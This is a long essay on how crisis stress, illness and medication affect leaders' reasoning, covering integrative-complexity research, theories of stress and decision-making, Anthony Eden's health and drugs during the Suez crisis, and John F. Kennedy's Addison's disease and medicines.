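"They closed the strait after losing soldiers to weapons smuggled through it, and their worry about smuggling is reasonable. We need the grain that comes through it too. Waiting improves our chance of agreeing on joint inspections but leaves us with less food, so we will offer inspections until Friday, and then our ships will sail."

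The first two sentences of the second version would score about 3 on their own, because they accept two concerns without connecting them. The ships sail on Friday in both versions. The score measures the structure of a leader's reasoning, which can be complex or simple whether it leads to war or peace.

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, compared five crises. The complexity of leaders' communications fell between the early phase and the climax in the two that ended in war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. It held steady or rose in the three that ended without war: the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany challenged France over Morocco, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Five crises are too few to establish a rule, but several of the same countries appear in both groups, so national habits of speech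 can't easily explain the difference.

In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) studied UN General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Israeli, Arab and American speeches became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, but Soviet speeches did not. Israel's complexity scores fell furthest. Israeli and Arab scores were low again in 1976, and Suedfeld and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the civil war in Lebanon or might predict a major new war. Egypt and Israel instead moved towards peace. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 1978, but that conflict was smaller than the wars of 1967 and 1973.

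### What a low score means

A leader's integrative complexity could fall because stress has exhausted the ability to weigh alternatives, or because the leader has already decided. Surprise attacks help to separate these explanations. In *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, Suedfeld and Bluck (1988) proposed that a fall in an opposing government's complexity could warn of an attack. The attacker's scores fall beforehand and the victim's don't. This would fit either explanation, since the victim doesn't know what is coming, but an attacker who has already chosen the day has an obvious reason to stop discussing alternatives.

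The case of Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, is better evidence that stress lowers complexity. His complexity score was generally high through his adult life. During the war it fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran short of men and supplies. It rose as soon as he decided to surrender, and stayed high until he died. If making a decision were enough to lower the score, Lee's should have stayed low after he decided to surrender. The drop is also relative to his own usual level.

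Illness doesn't seem to affect complexity in the same way as war. Suedfeld and colleagues report that men's scores tend to rise during personal crises, such as illness, a death in the family or the end of a marriage, and fall again afterwards. Women's scores have not shown this change. Personal crises may differ from war because people feel they can do something about a personal problem but not about a war. The finding combines illness with other kinds of trouble, and scores do fall as people approach death, so it doesn't show that sick leaders think better. But it is a reason not to assume that when a leader in a crisis is also ill, the illness adds more of the same narrowing.

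A leader who scores low on complexity can still make a good decision. Neville Chamberlain's thinking was fairly complex at the Munich conference in 1938, but Hitler, whose thinking was not, outmanoeuvred him. Winston Churchill took a simple view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and most historians now think he was right. Complex thinking also takes time and effort, and it can lead people to give weight to trivial information. Researchers can therefore use the score to detect a change in how a leader is thinking, but they still have to show that the change did harm.

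### Speechwriters and bargaining

Leaders choose their words for an audience, and staff write many of their speeches. A president might sound inflexible to scare an opponent while weighing every option in private. If this explained the results, complexity should fall in public statements but not in private ones. Two studies that Suedfeld and colleagues review found such a difference, and three did not. Private letters are an imperfect test, because famous people know that historians may read them.

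Other evidence is harder to explain as a performance. Leaders planning a surprise attack have reason to sound thoughtful and open to compromise, but their scores fall. Students wrote more simply when experimenters exposed them to stressful noise, and also as an exam got closer. When a society was under acute stress, even novelists and scientists with no part in the crisis wrote more simply about other subjects.

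Writing by staff seems to affect the scores less than one might expect. Studies that scored a leader's personal letters and public statements from the same period found no significant difference between the two, possibly because leaders edit important speeches heavily and hire writers who think as they do. This finding is less reassuring where officials write everything, as they do for Japanese prime ministers. Because staff help write the texts, a score may reflect the thinking of the leader's whole office, so it is weak evidence about one person's health.

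Political position also affects the complexity score. Politicians speak more simply when they attack a government than when they run one, and Canadian politicians speak more simply in election campaigns than in parliament. An approaching election alone could therefore explain a fall in complexity.

### A larger sample of crises

Early studies compared a few famous crises, most of which researchers chose because they knew the outcome. *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) used a much larger set. An international database lists 175 crises involving the United States, Britain or Russia (including the Soviet Union) between 1918 and 2019, and there was enough text for 142 of them. A computer program scored 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 leaders of these countries.

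Complexity tended to be low in the two months before a crisis began, as the earlier studies would suggest. During a crisis, it was 0.07 points lower if a violent act had triggered the crisis, but 0.11 points higher if the country faced grave damage or a threat to its existence. Both effects are small compared with the range of averages for whole crises, from 1.29 (the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964) to 2.58 (Britain when Hitler remilitarised the Rhineland, 1936). The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear alone narrows a leader's thinking, because the gravest threats should be the most frightening.

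Leaders with lower complexity also responded more forcefully, but this link was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for violent triggers and the gravity of the threat. An attack on a leader's ships, for example, may lead the leader both to speak more simply and to shoot back. In a 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison did find that lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths. Complexity was not significantly linked to who started the violence or how successful the country was.

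The computer scores are only approximate. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, found that automatic scoring was faster than human scoring but so much less accurate that human coders were still worth using to forecast how a crisis would end. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a real effect, so Morrison's small numbers don't prove that the true effects are small.

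### Three accounts of what goes wrong

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann explained this narrowing in *Decision Making* (1977). They argued that people facing a dangerous choice search carefully if they think a better option exists and that they have time to find it. If they have lost hope of a better option, they avoid the problem by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of one option and the faults of the others, which Janis and Mann call bolstering. If they still have hope but think there is no time, they become "hypervigilant". Janis later wrote, in a passage quoted by George, that such a person jumps back and forth between alternatives and then "impulsively seizes on a hastily contrived solution" that promises quick relief.

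By this theory, an extra day should turn some panicky searches into careful ones, even if the danger is just as great, but do little for a leader who has given up hope. *Understanding the impact of emotional stress on crisis decision making* criticises the theory as circular, because Janis and Mann trace the stress to the act of deliberating and then use the stress to explain why deliberation goes badly. To avoid this, a researcher needs a measure of the conditions that doesn't depend on how well the leader decided.

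In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to a threat in similar ways. They take in less information, control moves towards the top, and everyone relies more on well-practised responses. The theory therefore predicts that an army will perform well if the war resembles the one it rehearsed, and badly if it does not.

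George is less gloomy about organisations, noting that stress often makes a bureaucracy search more widely for information and loosen its usual rules. But officials tend to apply existing plans unchanged when time is very short, when one crisis follows another, or when more messages arrive than they can read. Secrecy makes this worse because fewer people can question the plan.

Recent evidence on whether crises centralise control is mixed. *Decision‐Making in Public Health Crises* (Al qaf'an, Alford and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, mostly of COVID-19. In one study, health organisations moved decisions towards the top but also consulted more people. In another, organisations in North Carolina decentralised decisions. So threat doesn't always concentrate power, at least in an emergency that lasts for months.

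According to George, an event frightens an individual leader only if it looks threatening, and the fear affects the decision only through how the leader copes with it. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, Harry Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and then settled down to deal with the crisis. A brief period of blame or denial can give a leader time to recover, but one who has to act at once may decide before recovering.

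Like Easterbrook, George expects moderate stress to help and severe stress to harm. He admits that the tipping point varies between people, tasks and occasions, which makes his claim as hard to refute as Easterbrook's. He is more specific about the harms, predicting that leaders under acute stress will fall back on solutions that worked before, stop looking for information too early, neglect side effects, and believe that only the opponent can prevent a disaster. The 1914 documents fit most of this list, but George drew on Holsti's work in compiling it, so they aren't an independent test of it.

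Advisers can make the problem worse. A group under strain may give its members comfort and reassurance, and they may stop raising doubts to keep it. Janis called this groupthink. Suedfeld and colleagues describe a study in which American leaders' public statements were less complex in crises that Janis had blamed on groupthink than in others, though researchers have since reclassified some of those crises. Walker and Watson's *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises* (1994) reports that British leaders' complexity rose in 1938 and 1939 as they moved from groupthink towards open argument between competing proposals. If this is right, how a leader runs meetings can offset some of the narrowing.

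### Fear and short decision time

Decision time, the interval between learning of a problem and having to choose, often shrinks just as fear grows, but either can happen without the other. A minister with only ten minutes to approve a routine loan is not afraid, and a president may be terrified even with three weeks until an ultimatum expires.

Time pressure can impair thinking even when there is no danger. In experiments, people who write a paragraph on a set theme score lower for complexity when their time is limited, because they leave out qualifications and alternatives and write down the first answer that comes to mind. Spoken answers also tend to score lower than written ones, probably because people plan them less. So a leader's remarks at a press conference may sound simple because they were hurried and unplanned, as anyone's would.

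Fear or strain can also lower complexity without an immediate deadline, as it did in the students exposed to noise. Lee's decline took almost two years, and the UN speeches became simpler months before each war. But Morrison's finding on grave threats suggests the opposite. Suedfeld's "cognitive manager" model could reconcile these findings. It treats complex thinking as an effort that people increase for important problems until exhaustion or competing demands force them to cut back. A grave threat would then raise complexity at first and lower it if the crisis dragged on. The model is plausible, but it can explain either a rise or a fall unless researchers specify in advance when exhaustion should begin.

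Fear can also make leaders think they have less time to act than they do. In 1914 no country could destroy its enemy's ability to fight back with one quick blow, but in the last week before the war leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could do this and meant to. Holsti concluded that being able to wait prevents a rush to war only if leaders also think that waiting is better than acting now, and that the enemy thinks so too.

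The experiments support both fear and lack of time as causes, but the historical studies don't separate the two well. A better test would compare crises with similar stakes but different amounts of time to decide. Until someone does this, a historian who finds a hurried, narrow decision can't tell from the documents alone whether fear narrowed it or the leader would have made the same decision calmly in the same time.

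### Leaders and commanders who coped

Crises that ended in disaster attract the most attention, which makes stress look more harmful than it may be. The International Crisis Behavior project, led by the political scientist Michael Brecher, produced detailed case studies of decisions in several countries. According to George, the studies found that in important respects decision-making often improved in a crisis or remained acceptable. He adds that the researchers couldn't measure how much stress each person felt. A government that performed well may have been under moderate stress, which is helpful according to most theories.

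George also gives examples of people who broke down. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, temporarily gave up his duties before the war of June 1967, suffering from stress or possibly nicotine poisoning. A senior official told George that two advisers helping Kennedy in October 1962 became passive and could not do their jobs. Colleagues noticed and took over their work. Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt became incapacitated after military defeats in 1962 and 1967, too late to explain the decisions that led to those defeats.

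Holsti recognized the problem with relying on the 1914 crisis alone. He wrote that if its pattern appeared in only one crisis out of ten, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, but that this would be little comfort in a world with nuclear weapons.

Experience may be one reason some people cope. Al qaf'an and colleagues reviewed a study of commanders at a terrorist attack with many casualties. The commanders made most of their critical decisions in the first 30 minutes, when they knew very little. Their main task was to work out what was happening, and they relied on their knowledge and experience of earlier large incidents. Uncertainty was greatest after these first decisions, so they had to adjust those decisions later.

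Experienced people can evidently act quickly without freezing. But the study described the commanders' decisions without assessing their quality, and it relied partly on the commanders' memories. Al qaf'an and colleagues even list the influence of experience as a possible bias. Ambulance commanders have also trained for emergencies roughly like those in the study, while a head of government may face a nuclear alert or a surprise invasion for the first time.

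## Eden at Suez and the effects of fever, stimulants and sedatives

Anthony Eden had been foreign secretary for about ten years before he became Britain's prime minister in April 1955, so he was well prepared for an international crisis. On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which carried much of Western Europe's oil. Three months later Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, then invaded on the pretext of separating the two armies. American financial pressure forced Britain to stop, and Eden resigned in January 1957. He was unwell and taking several drugs throughout the crisis. His illness and the drugs may help to explain why he misjudged the Americans so badly, although at least one healthy colleague made the same mistake. They probably don't explain why he wanted to overthrow Nasser.

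### A damaged bile duct

The liver makes bile, a digestive fluid, and the gall bladder stores it. In 1953 a surgeon in London removed Eden's gall bladder and damaged the duct that carries bile to the gut, perhaps cutting it through. *Iatrogenic Biliary Injury during Cholecystectomy* (Tebala and Nuzzo, 2020) dates the operation to 12 April and reports that bile was leaking by the next day. Surgeons operated again to drain it. On 10 June a specialist in Boston, Dr Cattell, joined the bile duct directly to the small intestine.

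The join gradually narrowed. Bacteria multiply in bile that can't drain, and a join of this kind also lets them enter from the intestine. The resulting infection of the bile ducts, cholangitis, tends to come and go. Attacks bring pain, high fever and violent shivering, but the patient may feel fairly well between them. So Eden could have been seriously ill one weekend and much like his usual self a week later.

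Eden's fevers had returned well before Suez. Robert Carr, his former parliamentary aide, told the historian Peter Hennessy that Eden had a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C) when he made Carr a junior minister, about ten months before the crisis. His illness also continued after the crisis. *Eden Recovering From Successful Operation*, an April 1957 news story archived in Papers Past, reports that surgeons in Boston had just repaired his bile duct again.

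Infection can affect the mind even without a high fever. In *Cytokine-associated emotional and cognitive disturbances in humans* (2001), Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues injected 20 healthy men with a tiny amount of bacterial toxin. For a few hours, the men were more anxious and depressed and did worse on memory tests than after a dummy injection. This supports the idea that Eden thought less well during an attack, but provides little evidence about his thinking in the days afterward.

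### What Eden took

The best evidence about Eden's medicines is a letter by his doctor, Sir Horace Evans, which *The premiership of Sir Anthony Eden* (Cook, 2021) quotes from a 2005 article by David Owen. Evans listed two barbiturate sedatives "every night", three grains of Sodium Amytal and one and a half of Seconal (about 290 milligrams in total), and "often a tablet of Drinamyl every morning". Eden also took pethidine, an opioid, for pain.

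Drinamyl, known in Britain as "purple hearts", combined dexamphetamine with a small dose of the barbiturate in Sodium Amytal. Dexamphetamine makes the brain release more dopamine and noradrenaline, so people feel more awake, energetic and confident. The barbiturate reduces the jitters. A standard tablet contained 5 milligrams of dexamphetamine, a low dose.

Owen, a doctor, writes that even moderate doses of amphetamines can cause insomnia, restlessness, anxiety, irritability and overconfidence, and that prolonged use leads to fatigue. In *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* (Morris, 2006), the pharmacologist Malcolm Lader said that people on Drinamyl become "disinhibited" and act out of character. Larger doses can make them paranoid, and in extreme cases they lose touch with reality. These are clinical opinions, and experiments with single doses have found milder effects.

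In *Acute administration of d-amphetamine decreases impulsivity in healthy volunteers* (2002), Harriet de Wit and colleagues gave 36 people a placebo and 10 and 20 milligram doses of d-amphetamine on different days. On the drug, people were better at stopping an action they had begun and more willing to wait for a larger reward, which is the opposite of what we would expect if amphetamine made a prime minister rash.

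The evidence that amphetamines make people overconfident is better, but mixed. In *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts in healthy people* (2013), Irena Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Martha Farah gave 46 young adults 20 milligrams of mixed amphetamine salts on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drug did little to improve their scores on tests of memory, self-control and creativity, but they thought it had improved their performance more than the placebo had. In a military study of sleep loss, *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep deprivation* (1997), Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau kept 41 people awake for 64 hours and gave them dexamphetamine, a placebo or the newer stimulant modafinil. Modafinil made people overrate their performance, but 20 milligrams of dexamphetamine did not.

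*Gambling When Sleep Deprived* (2012), by William Killgore, Nancy Grugle and Thomas Balkin, may be the most relevant study for a tired leader. After 44 hours awake, volunteers took caffeine, modafinil, 20 milligrams of dexamphetamine or a placebo, then played the card game in which sleepless players keep choosing the losing decks. All three stimulants made people feel less sleepy and react faster, but those who took them still chose cards as badly as the placebo group. A stimulant could therefore make an exhausted prime minister look and feel fit for a meeting without restoring his judgment.

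High doses are much more dangerous. In *Dextroamphetamine* (1972), John Griffith and colleagues gave former amphetamine users doses around the clock, and most became paranoid within a few days. They had taken more than 100 milligrams in all, the amount in over twenty Drinamyl tablets.

Eden's sleeping pills may have mattered as much as the Drinamyl. The body takes about a day to clear half a dose of Sodium Amytal, so someone who takes 200 milligrams every night goes to bed with about another 200 milligrams left over from earlier nights. Malpas and colleagues found that a single bedtime dose still affected volunteers' behaviour and brain activity the next day, in *Persistent behavioural and electroencephalographic changes after single doses of nitrazepam and amylobarbitone sodium* (1970). Regular users become partly tolerant, so Eden may have felt this less than the volunteers did. None of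 these experiments combined nightly barbiturates, a morning stimulant, an opioid and a recurring infection, and doing so would be unethical.

### From nationalisation to resignation

The table shows Eden's health alongside his decisions. Most of the Cabinet dates come from minutes quoted by Hennessy (1996) in *The Colonel and the Drawing Room*. The dates of the meetings with the French come from Carlton's *Leadership and Change*. The number of doctors' visits comes from Stone-Lee's *Eden* (2006) and is based on Eden's diaries.

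| Date | Health and medicines | Decisions and events |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1956 | Eden later says he had to increase his drugs from about now | Nasser nationalises the canal company |
| 27 July | – | The Cabinet agrees to use force if necessary and orders military preparations |
| August | – | A committee of ministers plans an invasion |
| 3 September | – | President Eisenhower warns Eden in writing against using force |
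| 5 October | Fever of 106°F (41.1°C); Eden goes into hospital | British and Egyptian ministers are about to negotiate at the United Nations |
| 14 October | – | Two French envoys bring Eden the plan for an Israeli attack |
| 16 October | – | Eden and his foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, meet French leaders in Paris |
| 22–24 October | – | Britain, France and Israel make their secret agreement at Sèvres, outside Paris |
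| 25 October | – | The Cabinet agrees to intervene if Israel attacks |
| 29 October | – | Israel attacks Egypt |
| 30 October | – | Britain and France issue an ultimatum to both sides |
| 31 October | Eden has consulted doctors at least ten times since 26 July | British aircraft begin bombing Egyptian airfields |
| 5–6 November | – | Troops land, and Britain agrees to a ceasefire on the second day |
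| 23 November–14 December | Eden rests in Jamaica | Ministers in London arrange the withdrawal |
| 20 December | – | Eden denies in Parliament that he knew of the Israeli attack in advance |
| 8–9 January 1957 | Eden tells the Cabinet about his drugs | He informs the Queen on the 8th and formally resigns on the 9th |

The Cabinet agreed to use force ten weeks before Eden's October fever, and the French brought their plan nine days after the fever. The secret agreement is therefore the decision most open to a medical explanation. But there is no daily record of what Eden took, so nobody can say whether he had one tablet, several or none on the mornings of 14, 16 and 24 October.

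### Owen and Thorpe

Owen concludes that a healthy Eden would not have contemplated the Suez plan. He cites Evans's letter as proof that Eden was taking an amphetamine, which some people had denied, and argues that patients on such drugs very often raise the dose themselves when they are struggling, without telling their doctors. The fever of 5 October also came shortly before the decisive meetings, and in Owen's view Eden then acted in a way that fits the known effects of the drugs but not his record as a patient diplomat.

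The letter is good evidence that Eden took Drinamyl, but weaker evidence of the dose he took during the crisis. Evans wrote it for any doctor who might treat Eden in New Zealand, where Eden went after resigning. In 2006 Morris reported that Owen had found a document by Eden's physician in the family archives confirming the prescription. That document may be the same letter, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

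Eden told the Cabinet on 9 January 1957 that since July he had been "obliged to increase the drugs considerably", along with the stimulants he took to counteract them. This supports Owen's guess about rising doses, though Eden said it while resigning on health grounds after a humiliating failure. He said the drugs had harmed his "inside", meaning his digestive system, but didn't say they had clouded his mind. Evans reportedly warned him in Jamaica that he couldn't go on relying on stimulants to do the job. Cook dates that conversation to January 1957, but Eden had left Jamaica by mid-December.

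D. R. Thorpe, a sympathetic biographer of Eden, had access to his medical records. In *The shadows of Suez*, a review of the biography, Goodhart (2003) writes that Thorpe "produces strong evidence" that Eden stayed quite calm and was not dependent on drugs. In this account, Eden collapsed only after the expedition had stopped. Thorpe published before Owen's 2005 article, so he was answering older rumours, not the letter.

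The two men disagree less than it seems. Thorpe accepted that Eden's use of painkillers grew in the years after the operation, and that he also took amphetamines and barbiturates. Someone can take a drug every day without being dependent on it, and it can affect them without causing dependence or visible agitation. Thorpe's evidence counts against Eden having taken enough amphetamine to make him paranoid or manic, because people around him would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence against dulled judgment, which can be hard for others to see.

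Tebala and Nuzzo go much further than the records allow when they suggest that Eden's drugs were the ultimate reason for more than 3,000 casualties and might have caused a third world war. They assume that Eden would have kept the peace if his surgeon had been more careful.

### Eden before Suez

Eden's temper is often used as medical evidence, but it long predated the crisis. In *British Prime Ministers Since 1945*, King (2016) writes that well before July 1956 Eden telephoned ministers late at night sounding anxious and over-excited, took disagreement badly and kept changing his mind. Over the Christmas weekend of 1955 he rang Selwyn Lloyd thirty times. Evelyn Shuckburgh, his private secretary in the early 1950s, once struggled with him over a car window because Eden wanted to shout at the driver. His housemaster at Eton described him at sixteen as "volatile in disposition".

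Eden's hostility to Nasser also predated the nationalisation of the canal company and Eden's worst fever, in October 1956. In March 1956 King Hussein of Jordan dismissed General Glubb, the British officer who commanded his army, and Eden blamed Nasser. He screamed down the telephone at Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister, that he wanted Nasser destroyed and didn't care if anarchy followed in Egypt. That same month he told Shuckburgh to consider seriously whether Britain should reoccupy the canal zone.

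Eden at Suez is difficult to compare with a healthy Eden, however, because by 1956 he had been in and out of pain for years. Even before the 1953 operation, his staff carried a black tin box of painkillers on foreign trips, and when Shuckburgh took the job in 1951, his main worry was Eden's health. Shuckburgh also thought the tantrums were less serious than they looked, since Eden usually calmed down within minutes and they seldom affected policy.

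Some evidence suggests that Eden's behaviour changed in the autumn of 1956. The historian David Dutton, whom Cook quotes, found parts of his conduct "incomprehensible" in the light of everything known about him. In 1954 Eden had brokered a peace in Indochina and agreed to withdraw British troops from Egypt, against the wishes of many in his own party. Edward Heath, the government's chief whip, recalled finding Eden in the Cabinet room in October 1956, holding the secret agreement with France and Israel. Eden was "bright-eyed and full of life", and his tiredness seemed to have vanished. Cook wonders whether he had just taken a purple heart. He may have, but he might also have been cheerful because he thought he had found a way out of the crisis after three months of looking.

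Other witnesses saw nothing odd. Peter Tapsell, a former assistant, remembered Eden as "completely calm and collected" during furious scenes in the Commons, though he was watching from a distance. Clarissa Eden, who knew her husband best but also had the strongest reason to protect him, denied that illness or treatment had affected his conduct.

### Healthy colleagues and a French plan

Many others shared Eden's view of the crisis. On 27 July the Cabinet decided to use force in the last resort, alone if necessary. On 24 August the Commonwealth secretary, Lord Home, wrote to Eden that Britain would be "finished" if it lost the Middle East. Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, wrote the same day that if Nasser even appeared to win, the government and the country might as well go out of business. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, compared Nasser to Hitler, as Eden did, although he later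 opposed the invasion. The French suggested using an Israeli attack as the excuse for it.

Carlton goes further, arguing that Eden was making a strategic calculation. He thinks Eden had lost faith in the United States as a protector and saw a hostile ruler cutting off Britain's oil as the main danger to the country. A few months before the crisis, Eden had told the Soviet leaders in person that Britain would fight for its oil. Yet in July he didn't declare war. He let the dispute go to the United Nations, and by mid-October he seemed willing to accept a compromise that Lloyd was negotiating with Egypt. Carlton thinks Eden gave up the compromise because Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and other hardliners would have resigned and called him an appeaser. The mood at the Conservative Party's annual conference that week was also warlike. On this reading, the French offered Eden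 a more dependable ally and a way to save his government.

Carlton's strongest evidence for the alliance is a September proposal by Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, that France and Britain pool some of their sovereignty. Eden liked the idea of France joining the Commonwealth and asked officials to study it. But his government had withdrawn from the talks that created the European Economic Community, so he was hardly committed to European integration. Carlton concedes that there "may be some truth" in the picture of a desperate leader improvising. Israel was then threatening Jordan, which Britain was bound by treaty to defend, so Eden faced the absurd prospect of fighting on Egypt's side.

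Eden could have reasoned as Carlton describes and still overrated the chance of success if the Drinamyl made him too sure of himself. Carlton gives good grounds for thinking that Eden had reasons, but they don't show that he weighed them as well as he would have in 1954.

Eden also could not act alone, because a British prime minister needs the Cabinet's support to go to war. On 6 November, ministers forced him to stop. Smith (2020), in *In sickness and in power*, describes how the Cabinet, led by R. A. Butler, then managed without him for three weeks and withdrew British troops while he was in Jamaica. *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* argues that many senior ministers joined in the secret agreement and that Cabinet government still more or less worked.

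Butler remembered it differently, calling Eden a "one-man band". Eden's colleagues had some cause for complaint, since he wanted to keep planning within "the narrowest possible circle". A Downing Street file from August, in The National Archives' *Potential action by British Government in the wake of the Suez crisis* (1956), contains ministers' protests that they weren't being told enough about the military decisions. Ministers' formal approval is a weaker check when the prime minister controls what they know.

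### The aim, the secrecy and the misreading of Washington

Illness does very little to explain Eden's aim. He already wanted Nasser gone months before the canal crisis, and most of his Cabinet and the French government agreed that Nasser had to be stopped. In 1951, when Clement Attlee's government decided not to use force after Iran nationalised a British oil company, Eden implied that he would be tougher. Even Carr, who was sure that Eden's health decisively influenced how he conducted his policy, thought Eden might well have chosen the same basic policy if he had been fit.

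Eden's secrecy is more suggestive of a drug effect, since amphetamines can make people distrustful. In Paris on 16 October, he shut out the British ambassador, Gladwyn Jebb. Jebb told Hennessy (1987) in *An oral history of Suez* that he was furious. The ambassador in Washington knew nothing either. That summer Eden had also kept Harold Beeley, the Foreign Office's Middle East expert, out of the planning after Beeley advised working through the United Nations.

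The plan required secrecy, because Britain and France could pose as peacemakers only if nobody knew they had arranged the fighting. The French and Israelis kept quiet too. When Eden learned that his officials had signed a written agreement, he sent them back to Paris to get the other copies destroyed. This was dishonest, but he understood clearly what exposure would do to him. His treatment of Beeley fits a habit his staff had complained about for years, of sidelining people who gave unwelcome advice.

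The Cabinet also knew more than some of its members later admitted. On 23 October ministers heard about "secret conversations" with the Israelis in Paris, and two days later Eden warned them that people might accuse Britain of collusion. Robert Shepherd, a biographer of another minister, thinks Eden misled them by presenting a settled plan as a possibility. Hennessy thinks ministers could easily have worked that out and should have questioned him. Either way, Eden chose his words with some care, which one would not expect of a badly disoriented man.

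Eden's misreading of Washington is harder to excuse. Eisenhower had written on 3 September that American public opinion "flatly rejects the use of force" and that he couldn't see how force would succeed. Britain's ambassador, Roger Makins, repeatedly sent similar warnings. Eden still expected the president, who was days away from an election, to object mildly and then take no action. Eden slept badly, and his disregard of these warnings resembles the way sleep-deprived people fail to respond to feedback.

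Macmillan, however, was well and made the same error. He saw Eisenhower at the White House on 25 September and came home convinced that the president would not stand in Britain's way. Makins, the ambassador, was in the room and had heard nothing to justify this. As Chancellor, Macmillan was also responsible for the pound, through which the Americans applied their pressure. His optimism gave Eden a reason to discount Makins's warnings. Eden had also long resented the Americans, and in 1954 had complained that they wanted to replace Britain in Egypt and "run the world".

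Drugs, pain and poor sleep could still have made Eden less likely to notice that Macmillan's impression contradicted Eisenhower's letter. Carr may have meant something like this when he said that a healthy Eden would not have made such obvious miscalculations. The suggestion is plausible, and the case for impairment is stronger here than for the aim or the secrecy, but no record of Eden's thinking in those weeks confirms it.

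Eden recovered some perspective before he left office. In a private paper at the end of December, he questioned the value of British bases in Libya and the cost of the army in Germany, and wondered whether Britain should work more closely with Europe. He wrote that Suez had "not so much changed our fortunes as revealed realities". His bile duct still needed surgery and he was probably still taking the drugs that Evans listed, but he had rested for three weeks and was no longer running a war.

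## Kennedy's medicines in Vienna and in the Cuban missile crisis

Eden was ill throughout his only great crisis as prime minister, so there is no crisis he handled in better health to compare it with. John F. Kennedy's case comes closer to such a comparison because he confronted the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice. In June 1961, he met Khrushchev in Vienna while in severe back pain and on many medicines, and came away shaken. In October 1962, in less pain but still on many medicines, he got Soviet missiles out of Cuba without a war. Better health may have helped, but the two confrontations differed in many other ways. The comparison is also limited because the drug that worries historians most, an amphetamine injected by the New York doctor Max Jacobson, is missing from Kennedy's medical files.

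### Life without working adrenal glands

Kennedy had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands stop making enough cortisol and aldosterone. Cortisol helps maintain blood sugar and blood pressure, and aldosterone makes the kidneys hold on to salt. Patients become weak, lose weight and vomit. An infection, an operation or a few missed doses can set off an adrenal crisis, in which blood pressure collapses and the patient may die without immediate steroids.

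A London doctor diagnosed the disease in 1947 and gave Kennedy less than a year to live. Kennedy always denied having it, but two pathologists who had worked on his autopsy confirmed it in 1992, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Steroids kept him alive, first as pellets under the skin and later as tablets too. The historian Robert Dallek (2002) writes in *The Medical Ordeals of JFK* that Kennedy apparently neglected to take them on a trip to Japan in 1951. His temperature reached 106°F (41.1°C), and his doctors feared for his life.

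These steroids replaced cortisol, a hormone that Kennedy's body should have made itself, which was not the purpose of the dexamethasone that Trump took in 2020. A healthy body makes more cortisol under stress, so Kennedy's doctors raised his dose before press conferences and televised speeches as a normal part of his treatment.

His routine steroid dose was not especially high. Jácome Roca (2026), in *La compleja historia médica y endocrina del presidente John F. Kennedy*, lists his medicines from October 1961, including 10 milligrams of hydrocortisone (cortisol in medicine form) and two 2.5-milligram doses of prednisone. Prednisone is about four times as strong, so the total equals roughly 30 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day. The modern recommendation in Guideline Central's *Primary Adrenal Insufficiency* is 15 to 25 milligrams.

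David Owen thinks Kennedy took far more medication than he needed for long periods. According to Discover's *John F. Kennedy, speed freak?*, Owen blames the generous prescribing of the time and doctors who didn't always know what the others were giving him. The October list doesn't rule this out, because it omits the extra doses before speeches and any steroids in Jacobson's injections.

### Steroids, pain, opioids and sedatives

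The risk of a psychiatric reaction to steroids depends heavily on the dose. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program found in *Acute adverse reactions to prednisone in relation to dosage* (1972) that 1.3% of hospital patients taking 40 milligrams of prednisone a day or less had psychiatric reactions, compared with 18.4% of those taking more than 80. Kennedy's listed steroids add up to the equivalent of about 7.5 milligrams of prednisone.

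Too little steroid can harm thinking as well as the body. *Atypical Case of Schmidt's Syndrome in a Young Male* describes a 20-year-old with Addison's disease who often forgot to take his medicines. He arrived at hospital confused and slow to answer questions, with a blood pressure of 85/55. A president in that state could not have run a meeting. The patient also had diabetes and an underactive thyroid, so the missed steroids may not explain all of his confusion.

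Pain competes for attention, and Kennedy could not sit for long without it, as Harold Macmillan, by then Britain's prime minister, noted when they met in December 1961. In *Chronic pain patients are impaired on an emotional decision-making task* (2004), Vania Apkarian and colleagues gave 26 people with chronic back pain the kind of card game on which sleepless volunteers had done badly. On average, healthy players chose from the good decks 22.6 more times than from the bad ones, and the back patients only 13.4 more times. The patients in most pain during the game did worst, although their attention, short-term memory and intelligence tested normal. The study can't separate the effects of pain from those of whatever else comes with years of it, but it gives reason to doubt that refusing painkillers would have made Kennedy think more clearly.

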